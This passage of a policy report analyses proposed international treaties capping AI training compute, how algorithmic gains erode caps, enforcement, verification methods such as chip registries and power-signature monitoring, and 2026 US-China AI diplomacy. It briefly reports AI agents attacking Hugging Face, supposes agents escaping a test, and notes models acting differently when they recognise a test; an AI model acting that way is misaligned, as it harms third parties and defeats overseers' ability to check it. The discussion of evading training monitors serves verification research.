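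100,000 × (9 × 10¹⁴) × (1.3 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is more than a thousand times MIRI's cap.

The weak point is the existing stock of chips, and Mint acknowledges that a pause might fail without a thorough census of it. A hundred thousand B200s are equivalent to about 230,000 H100s, and Epoch AI's middle estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is nearly three times as large. A census that missed as many chips as have been smuggled would leave enough for another Astra, although a secret developer would still have to gather a good part of them from many different owners.

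### How better algorithms erode a cap

A cap counts operations, and developers keep finding ways to get more out of each one. Suppose the efficiency of training improves by a factor *g* every year. After *t* years, a run at the cap *C* is worth as much as a run of

C × gᵗ

would have been at the start. With an illustrative cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and a threefold yearly gain, three years make it worth

10²⁴ × 3³ = 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

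and with a sixteenfold gain

10²⁴ × 16³ ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP

In the slower case, a developer could legally train a model nearly as good as the hypothetical one with 400 billion weights. In the faster case, the legal model would have more than three times the effective compute estimated for Astra, and the cap would no longer restrain anyone.

The threefold rate is close to the historical average. Scher and colleagues take it from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, whose uncertainty range is about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. The sixteenfold rate is a hypothetical bad case far above that range, though it could become realistic if AI systems took over most of the research. A single invention can also improve efficiency suddenly. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven when it appeared in 2017.

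Better algorithms weaken the limits on chips in the same way. Under MIRI's assumptions, 16 H100s need two years to reach the cap. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same chips could train an equally good model in 27 days after three years. With sixteenfold gains a year, they would need about four hours. Even at the slower rate, governments would have to cut the limit from 16 H100s to less than one, roughly the power of three high-end gaming cards, to maintain the same protection. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumers' computers and think it would be wrong to try.

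A conditional treaty can respond by lowering its threshold. If the threshold were revised only at the yearly meeting Miotti and Wasil propose, it could fall up to threefold behind. Heim and Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, recommend a review as often as every couple of months. But a threshold that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and keeps up with threefold yearly efficiency gains falls to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years. That is less compute than EU start-ups can now get for free, so the auditors would have to deal with thousands of small developers.

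MIRI proposes banning research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep a cap effective. The list of approved methods would help enforce the ban, because inspectors who found an unknown technique in a training run would know that somebody had done forbidden research. But the ban would have to work very well. If it only halved the yearly gain in training efficiency, from threefold to 1.5-fold, a run at the cap after ten years would still match one using 58 times as much compute today.

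The hardwired pause has no compute cap for efficiency gains to erode, but the estimate that it would last a decade still depends on the pace of those gains. At the historical rate, the compute needed to train a given model would fall by a factor of 59,000 in ten years, and 16 hidden H100s could then reproduce a 10²⁷ FLOP run in under two weeks. The estimate is therefore plausible only if progress slows a great deal. It probably would, because researchers test new training methods by training models, and the pause would take away most of the chips they use for that. It is unclear how much progress would slow, particularly if AI systems could find improvements with small experiments.

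*Is a pause enforceable?* (Barten and Koopmanschap, 2026) estimates that governments can enforce a pause as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That threshold is higher if the developer actively hides the chips. If research cuts the compute needed threefold each year, training a model like Astra in the same time would take fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents after about three years. A more capable model would take longer to fall below the threshold. Unless research is slowed, the historical trend therefore allows a pause of several years, but probably not ten.

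*AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that governments estimate how long a skilled team would need to get from what the treaty permits to a dangerous AI system, and tighten the rules when that time becomes too short. The advantage is that a single measure would cover chips, algorithms and existing models. But two rival governments would probably argue about the estimate every year, whereas they can count chips together.

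### Sanctions and force

A government can fine a company that breaks the rules or close its data centre, but it is harder to deal with a government that breaks them or never joins. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, members would start with diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions, and would refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the agreement. If a state still worked towards superintelligence, members could take "protective actions" to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues note that chips are also easier to disable when they are in a few known sites, and expect members could usually shut down a data centre without much collateral damage.

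Sanctions alone have a mixed record. The UN has imposed them on North Korea since 2006 without stopping its nuclear weapons programme. A ban on sales of chips and chipmaking machines might work better, because North Korea could make plutonium at home but no country can yet make frontier AI chips without foreign suppliers.

Enforcing a compute treaty by force would raise a legal problem as well as risk war. The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization. A training run is hard to describe as an armed attack, and a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined it. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. If the United States and China both wanted to stop a third country, they might get the Council's approval,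 but Russia, Britain or France could still veto it.

Scher and colleagues reply that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. If they are right, the risk of a limited strike may be worth taking. But a government that doubts their claim would see the strike as an act of aggression and might retaliate, so force would be most dangerous when states disagree about the threat.

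Neither the United States nor China could use force against the other's data centres without risking nuclear war, so their compliance would depend on what they expect to lose if the agreement collapses. The Mint article describes this as a repeated game, in which a country that cheats gains an advantage now but then faces a rival that has also resumed training. This deters cheating only if the rival finds out in time and the cheating country cannot win the race first. Fithian thinks suppliers could greatly slow either country if it openly refused to pause, but that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one.

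### Lost benefits and the length of a pause

The Institute for Progress (IFP), in its report on pacing AI research, sets out the objection that a pause would slow economic growth and delay new technologies and cures. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up useful capabilities, cost industry money and surrender the American lead. They answer that people could keep using current models and that the carve-outs would protect narrow systems for medicine and transport. Holliday and his co-authors expect cheaper inference to spread the benefits of today's models.

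These replies reduce the loss but do not remove it, since the treaty may forbid a model that could help cure a disease. Scher and colleagues argue mainly from the size of the risk. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and cite a survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. These estimates are opinions, because there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a frequency. A ten-year delay seems justified at a 10% risk if it removes much of the danger, but if the risk is one in 100,000, the deaths of people waiting for a cure could outweigh the benefit.

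The pause would also let companies that already have frontier models keep their lead for years. Mint warns that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them.

Some researchers therefore want a shorter or later pause. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes a pause by the United States and China. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group does not oppose growth but wants to avoid the risks that could spoil it. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Scher and colleagues object to fixing a short period in advance. They argue that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but alignment could take longer, and that a government can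 more easily end a long pause early than extend a short one at the last moment.

The length also matters because cheating can become harder to catch in time as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause in which both countries obey the rules but their stocks of chips keep growing. The gap between the countries stays the same, but each year either could build a forbidden model faster if it cheated. Each therefore needs more and more monitoring of the other, and cooperation stops being worthwhile once the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. In the model, cooperation lasts until month 31.8 if the cost of monitoring is halved, and is impossible from the start if the cost is doubled. Even with the cheaper monitoring, cooperation would last only about half of Plan A's five years. The exact month depends on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism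 is convincing and is a reason to prefer the hardwired pause, under which the new chips could not be used for training.

### Abuse by authoritarian governments

MIRI's research ban carries the greatest risk of abuse. To enforce it, governments would have to identify the people who can improve AI training (thousands or tens of thousands, by Scher and colleagues' estimate), interview them about their work and encourage their coworkers to report violations. An official could use the same powers against a critic or a business rival.

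Scher and colleagues reply that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts publication of nuclear research. They propose to define the forbidden research narrowly and involve several countries in controlling it. They also argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence would put one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history.

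The last argument will persuade only those who think superintelligence is close. The proposed safeguards also matter more in the United States than in China, where the government can already monitor researchers and would gain little power from the ban. The American government would need new authority over what scientists may study and publish. Courts could limit that authority, but limiting it too much would weaken the ban.

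The conditional treaty and the hardwired pause intrude less on individuals, since they deal mainly with companies and chip factories. But Holliday says manufacturers could set inference-only chips to run only approved models. Whoever approves the models would then decide which AI systems people can use. A government that approved only models that repeat its own version of history could have that version etched into every chip, and users could not switch to another model.

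### Gains after training

All three treaties aim mainly at training, but a developer can also improve a finished model by spending more compute on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes several ways to do this. The model can reason at greater length or make repeated attempts, and developers can combine the answers of several models or add software that lets a model work through a task as an agent. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 5% of its attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. After 60 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

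1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Companies can use more compute to run a model without changing its weights or its training compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that rules based on the scale of initial training weaken as companies turn to such methods. *Beyond Training* suggests counting compute across both training and inference, but a regulator who approves a model cannot know how much compute its users will later devote to running it.

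MIRI's limit on further training stops developers from making large changes to old models, but the agreement does not restrict prompting or other methods that leave the weights unchanged. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They want governments to act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, because controls on inference would have to be much more invasive.

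Nautilus traces some of the recent alarm to the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack running on existing models, so a ban on further training would not have prevented it. The conditional treaty could do more to prevent such attacks, provided that auditors test a model with as much inference compute as an attacker might use and can order restrictions afterwards. But models trained below the compute threshold would not be audited, even if they perform much better when given repeated attempts.

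The hardwired pause could make such gains easier to achieve. If Taalas's claim is right, its HC1 chip makes many more attempts in the same time than an H200 running the same model. The HC1 also has some rewritable memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for a task. Somebody could train an adapter for computer intrusion on a few old chips and then run it on approved hardware. However, repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds and somebody can tell when it has, and an adapter cannot easily give a weak model the general ability of a stronger one. A pause on training would therefore slow AI progress considerably, but models would still improve while it lasted.

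## How compliance with a compute agreement could be checked

A government that gives up training large models will want proof that its rivals have given it up too. Members of a compute agreement would verify it mostly by tracking how many chips exist, where they are and what they compute. Every check would also expose something that a state may lawfully keep secret, such as a company's training methods or the site of a military computer. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance* and consider it the central political difficulty for some agreements.

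Two surveys assess how ready the checks are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long many of them would take to develop. Ansari classifies 20 hardware mechanisms as ready, in need of engineering, in need of research, or speculative.

| Check | What it detects | What it reveals | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
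| Factory production records | Chips that nobody registered | Output and customers | Feasible now | Ready for monitoring; engineering for full control |
| Registry of owners and sites | Unreported sales and moves | Who has how much compute, and where | Under a year | Engineering |
| Location check by signal delay | Chips taken to another country | Rough location | 2 to 4 years | Engineering; research for tamper-resistant versions |
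| Inspection and counting | Registered chips that are missing | Layout and security of the site | Under a year | Ready |
| Power and other outside measurements | Hidden training | General pattern of work | Difficult against a hostile state | Ready if operators cooperate; otherwise engineering |
| Limits on links between chips | Forbidden connections | Network layout | Possible with existing equipment | Engineering; speculative if built into chips |
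| Re-running declared work | False declarations | Code and weights, if security fails | Needs a jointly trusted data centre | Research |
| Meters on or beside the chip | Undeclared computation | Depends on the design | Under 2 years to design and test one version | Research |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects | Anything the witness knows | Strong precedent | Not covered |

Much of the disagreement between the surveys comes from their different assumptions about the opponent. Scher and Thiergart assume a state that physically possesses the chips and may spend billions of dollars on cheating. Ansari rates each method by its most advanced publicly documented version, and often gives a second, lower rating for use against a hostile state.

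### From the factory to the data centre

Chips are easiest to count where they are made, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could compare a factory's output with the number of chips that later appear in the registry. They could also check it against deliveries of high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make. The records would show how many chips TSMC makes for each customer, which would be useful information for competitors.

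In a registry, every chip has a unique number, and its owner reports where it is and who it is sold to. Inspectors can then look for contradictions, such as one number in two places. Ansari mentions that tiny manufacturing differences, which would identify each chip like a fingerprint, might protect against copied numbers, but this method still needs research. The registry also depends on owners telling the truth, and anyone who can read it can see where a country's computing power is located.

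A location check relies less on the owner's word. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and the round trip takes at least

2 × 2,600 km ÷ 300,000 km/s ≈ 17 milliseconds

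A chip in Johor, just across the strait, could answer a server in Singapore in a few milliseconds, and the server could use the reply time to estimate the chip's maximum distance. An owner can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip seem farther away. The weak point is the chip's cryptographic key, because if someone extracts it, another machine in Johor can reply in place of a chip that has left.

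Ansari cites an estimate by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in existing chips would withstand an attack by a determined state. Both can be right, because a cheap software check could catch a smuggler who sells H200s to the wrong customer, while a treaty between the United States and China would need better-protected chips.

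### Counting a sample, and the chips nobody listed

Inspectors cannot look at every chip in a large country, but they do not have to. Suppose a state has registered a million chips and secretly moved 2% of them away from their declared sites. The inspectors draw 150 numbers at random from the registry and go to find those chips. Each has a 98% chance of being in place, so the chance that at least one is missing is

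1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

The number of checks needed depends much more on the size of the violation than on the size of the registry. Checking 150 chips would work about as well for a registry of ten million as for one of a million. But a two per cent violation in a registry of a million is 20,000 chips, whereas MIRI's limit for an undeclared cluster is 16 H100s. To have a 95% chance of noticing that 16 chips out of a million were missing, inspectors would have to check about 170,000.

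An inspection also proves only that the chips were there that day. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest cameras inside data centres and jointly monitored gates, which they think states could set up in less than two years. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a good precedent. Under it, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked what left through its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

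The calculation fails if the state never registered the 20,000 chips. The inspectors then draw their 150 numbers from the 980,000 chips on the list and find every one in place. A larger sample, or even a complete count of the registered chips, would give the same result, because neither can include an unregistered chip.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls, verification would fail first at accounting for existing chips. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. One state is unlikely to have them all, but a state with even a tenth of them would be a serious problem.

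Satellites can find large data centres. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for an enforceable pause at about this capacity. A site with a tenth of that capacity can use the same kind of air-cooled machinery as hospitals and hotels, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container. Software that Joshua Clymer tested on satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below. A state that actively hides a site could probably conceal a larger one, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

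Production records are the best way to detect unregistered chips. If inspectors know how many chips factories have made, they can subtract the number registered or scrapped to work out how many are missing, though not where they are. This would work well for chips made after an agreement starts. For the millions already sold, Scher and Thiergart know of no central record, so investigators would have to compile one from sales documents and declarations.

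### Telling training from inference

Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to determine whether the chips are training a model or only running one, since the same chips can do both. They could usually tell by reading the code, but the code and weights may be among the most valuable secrets a state has. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

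Another reason this step is the hardest is that inspectors have to show that something did not happen on any of the chips at any time. The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less clear. Developers now train models partly by having them generate many answers and rewarding the good ones, so a training run can include a great deal of inference. Ansari expects the two to become harder to separate as they converge.

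#### The rhythm of a training run

Measuring a data centre's electricity use is one promising way to check for large training runs. In such a run, thousands of chips calculate together and then slow down while they exchange results, about once a second, so the data centre's power use rises and falls at the same rate. Chips that answer users' questions handle a constantly changing mix of requests, so their power use lacks this regular pattern. Inspectors can therefore look for the pattern with a meter on the supply cable, without access to the model or its data.

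*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated data to test whether a power meter can detect AI training from the regular beat it produces in a datacentre's power use. The beat drifts when chips overheat or network links slow down, so the paper used a sonar method for tracking drifting signals. When the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Of the eight kinds of disguise tested, only one worked well, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. With a full day of readings, the method still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs.

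In small experiments, that disguise also made training two to four times as expensive. This is a real deterrent, but it falls far short of Scher and Thiergart's standard, under which a violation should take, for example, more than a hundred times as long as it otherwise would. The larger weakness is that no one has yet tested the method on a real data centre, and other machinery with a regular cycle can cause false alarms.

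Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used real measurements, but only from a single H200 running a very small model. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers on labelled examples of training and inference. These were right about 97% of the time, but in one study the rate fell to 43% for a disguise the classifier had not seen in training. Kimpson instead recorded only the permitted work and treated anything that looked different as suspicious. This method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches of forbidden training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds.

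It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At the same rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine the readings from many chips before acting on any of them.

The method also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. If inspectors forget to record a permitted task, the monitor will usually sound the alarm whenever the operator performs it, so the inspectors will notice their mistake. But if the operator manages to run some training during the recording, the monitor can learn to ignore training, and the inspectors will see no sign that anything is wrong. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector review the code while taking the first measurements. That would make the recording more trustworthy, but the operator would have to reveal the code at least once.

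#### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by limiting the links between chips. Scher and Thiergart would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could still carry text to users, since a thousand users who each receive 50 tokens a second need only about 200 kilobytes a second. Groups that train one model together normally have to exchange a correction for every weight, which is about 800 gigabytes per exchange for the hypothetical model with 400 billion weights. Over a link of one megabyte a second, each exchange would take more than nine days.

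Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart think this could be one of the most effective methods if governments needed one soon. Ansari is more sceptical, because developers are learning to train models with fewer data exchanges. The team behind INTELLECT-1, a model trained across several continents, synchronised its sites only once every 38 minutes. A proposal that Ansari describes would allow just under one gigabyte a second between groups of chips, which is enough to transfer 800 gigabytes in about 13 minutes. The limit would have to be far lower to prevent such training, and it would then also hamper lawful uses such as generating video.

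*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) also focuses on communication, but proposes monitoring the link between a whole data centre and the outside world, which avoids placing a device on every chip. The method is meant to help confirm what an operator declares, but it does not determine whether the declared work is allowed.

### Re-running declared work and metering chips

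Inspectors can learn more if the operator declares what every chip has been doing. During a training run, the operator would save copies of the weights at intervals and record which data it used. Inspectors would choose two copies, rerun the training from the earlier one, and check whether it produced the later one. They would do this in a data centre that both sides trusted, and would learn only whether the results matched.

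Inspectors aim to account for enough chip-hours that too few remain for a forbidden training run. Suppose they have confirmed how 99% of the chip-hours on 10,000 H100s were used over a month. At 40% utilization, the other 1% amounts to about 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's cap. For a country with a million H100s, the same 1% is about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the cap. The share that inspectors can leave unexplained therefore has to shrink as a country's stock of chips grows.

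No jointly trusted data centre exists yet. Each government would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a way to copy its secrets, either in the software or in the chips. Ansari also points out that methods for proving how a model was trained are not yet provably secure.

A meter attached to the chip could do some of this checking automatically. In one design, a small processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed box and either counts operations or compares the chip's memory with the operator's declaration. Opening the box destroys the chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for mechanisms inside the chip, and another four years before they are widespread enough. The sealed box is faster because nobody has to redesign the AI chip or wait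 for owners to replace old ones, but inspectors must first find the chips.

Some designs would also let a regulator slow or stop a chip remotely by refusing to renew a licence. Few governments would accept this if the regulator were in Washington. Requiring several states to agree first would help, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

A secret AI project needs engineers and researchers, and some of them may reveal it. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and there is plenty of experience with both from arms control. Hundreds to thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI development or advanced chipmaking. Inspectors could ask where they work and investigate if several disappear from public life.

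Witnesses can explain things that no meter measures, such as why a company built a data centre. They may also reveal lawful secrets, so an agreement would have to limit the questions they are asked. Relying on witnesses puts open societies at a disadvantage, because an engineer takes a much greater risk by talking in a state that imprisons leakers. Smaller projects employ fewer possible witnesses, and satellites also tend to miss their sites.

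### What nuclear inspectors can measure

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites in much the same way. States declare their material, and inspectors count it, install cameras and look for discrepancies. The difference is that the IAEA knows how much material matters. It defines a "significant quantity", roughly what a state needs for one bomb, as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For material that could be used directly in a weapon, the agency aims to detect the loss of that amount within about a month.

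The IAEA's figures for a significant quantity of nuclear material are based on physics and have stayed the same for decades, but an equivalent figure for chips would fall every time someone found a way to train models with less compute.

Inspectors can also identify uranium and plutonium by the radiation they emit, and a laboratory can measure how enriched a uranium sample is. Uranium enriched to 90% has few civilian uses, so its enrichment level is good evidence of its purpose. But inspectors can't tell by looking at an H100 chip whether it is running a hospital's chatbot or training a forbidden model.

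Nuclear work leaves traces. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a reactor. Syria cleared the site and put up a new building, but inspectors who came the following June still found particles of processed uranium. A developer who has finished a secret training run can move the weights elsewhere, erase the records and put the chips back to ordinary work, so inspectors who arrived nine months later might find nothing.

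Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate objects with serial numbers. A plant that processes plutonium always has a little stuck in its pipes, so it cannot account for every gram. Mauricio Baker, whom Ansari quotes, argues that with enough preparation AI verification would be no harder than the problems nuclear arms control has already solved. This is plausible for counting new chips but seems optimistic for finding old ones or proving what chips have computed.

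### Treaty-following AI

A more speculative proposal is to build compliance into the AI systems. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, describes agents that carry out a government's instructions but refuse any action that would violate a particular treaty. Suppose a state has signed a treaty that caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and an official asks such an agent to schedule a run of 10²⁵. The agent would look up the relevant provision, consider how a court or arbitrator might interpret it, and estimate the risk of a breach. If the risk were above an agreed level, it would refuse and perhaps suggest a smaller run.

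If the AI agents that states relied on refused to help them cheat, states would need fewer intrusive inspections. This would also deal with a newer problem. An agent that cares only about its government's interests might break a treaty without orders, and other states could not tell whether anyone had told it to.

The proposal depends on AI systems being able to interpret law, and they have become fairly good at it. In one experiment, researchers anonymously entered AI-written briefs in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock international court case for law students. The briefs received average to superior scores, though the judges found the legal analysis weak. An agent's explanation of its reasoning may also be misleading. When the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis questioned AI models about customary law, the models described the correct method but had not used it. Some models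 also behave differently when they recognise a test, so an agent that obeyed the treaty during a test might not obey it afterwards.

A more basic objection is that other governments would have to know which agents a state was using. A government could show inspectors a law-abiding agent and give the real work to another model or to people. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) partly addresses this with a mathematical check that takes milliseconds and tests whether a server used a model that behaves very differently from the one it was supposed to run. But the check works only on answers that someone submits to it. To rule out a second, undeclared agent, inspectors would need to know what all the state's chips were doing, and treaty-following AI was supposed to make that problem easier.

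Scher and Thiergart think developers could probably make today's systems refuse to violate international agreements after a few years of work. They think doing the same for much more capable systems could be as hard as solving alignment in general. A treaty that paused AI development until researchers had solved alignment could therefore not rely on this method to enforce the pause.

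## What states have agreed to, and why they hold back

As of late November 2026, no government had announced an international limit on its compute, so inspectors had nothing to check. The United States and China, which would have to lead any such agreement, took smaller steps that autumn. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. In November, President Trump and Xi also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

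*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' September statements, which match almost word for word. The main difference is the name of the technology. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House claimed the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The accounts of the November meeting differ more.

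| Subject | US account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed, next exchange "by November 2026" | Agreed, next exchange "in November 2026" |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders will use it | China respects the American term but writes "AI" |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Xi wants AI under human control; no mention of military decisions |
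| Limit on compute | None announced | None announced |

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Bessent explained the purpose of the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would help with a later treaty, because auditors in both countries would need to agree on what makes a model dangerous.

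It is unclear how far the dialogue has got. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour and also discussed trade, Taiwan and Iran. That left little time to discuss testing methods. China's foreign ministry said Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, but it described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

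The incident channel has a clearer use. Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese bank, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A quick message from Washington, with technical details that Chinese experts could check, might prevent that.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the public statements leave out who would staff the U.S.-China channel and what would happen after an alert. The nuclear precedents were more specific. When the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, they specified the cable's route and the equipment at each end. In 1971 they also promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve the detonation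 of a nuclear weapon. An AI channel needs a similar definition of which incidents to report, because companies have small security failures all the time and governments would not want to report every one.

Even a well-designed channel works only if the other government answers. After the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. A government may also hesitate to report an incident if doing so could reveal a weakness in its systems or embarrass one of its leading companies.

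### Human involvement in military decisions

Bessent announced the military agreement in a television interview on 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but later saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

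The first promise would cover a drone that picks its own target mid-battle, while the second might allow that drone if a general had ordered the battle. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who studies the evidence for an hour or one who has five seconds to press a button. US policy on autonomous weapons already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not always mean a person approving each target, so under the weaker reading the US military might not have to change anything.

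In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions. By contrast, when Xi met President Biden in Lima in November 2024, both governments published the same commitment to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

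The two leaders may well have discussed what Bessent described, and Xi's general words are compatible with it. But Bessent called it one of the trip's main achievements, so it is odd that China did not publish it. Until China does, the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is firmer evidence of what China has accepted. Neither promise is a treaty, and nobody has said how to check that either is being kept.

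### Trump, Xi and limits on compute

On the day he met Xi, Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but acknowledged that some bad elements needed careful management. Before the September summit, he had already written that both he and China wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. The Straits Times reports that he was also unwilling to restrict AI further in September because he wanted the United States to stay ahead.

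Trump's statements rule out a compute treaty for now, but not every kind of cooperation. He accepted the incident channel, which doesn't limit what American companies can train. His government also restricts compute heavily when it alone can decide whom to restrict. It released its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

Xi sounds more favourable to international rules. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he called for shared governance rules and technical standards. China has also made several formal proposals. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to stay under human control and for developing countries to have more say. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China would like to base in Shanghai.

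However, none of these proposals would cap compute. In its 2023 initiative, China objects to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and to unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. These objections are clearly aimed at American alliances and export controls. China's version of international governance would therefore give Chinese companies more chips, at least at first. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes the Chinese scholar He Weiwen, who wants the United States to take concrete steps to address the friction over its new chip rule.

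Even if the United States and China both wanted a limit, they would disagree about its form. The United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute as China. If both countries accepted the same cap on training runs, the United States would give up most of the advantage of its extra chips. If they instead froze their stocks of chips, China would have to remain behind for as long as the agreement lasted. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 took the second approach, with a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 for the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan. Japan came to resent its smaller share and announced its withdrawal in 1934.

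Most other governments, including India's and the UAE's, are trying to get more compute, and so is the EU. The EU's AI Act comes closest to a compute limit, but it only adds duties for developers of the largest models and does not limit model size.

### Calls for an international agency

More than 30 political leaders have called for an international AI agency. This goes further than the American and Chinese governments have been willing to, because an agency that can inspect data centres needs authority from the states where the centres are located. The United States hosts most of the world's AI compute, so an agency without American consent could inspect only a small part of it.

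The US government has objected even to much weaker bodies. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, which can write reports but cannot regulate. The United States and Paraguay voted against it.

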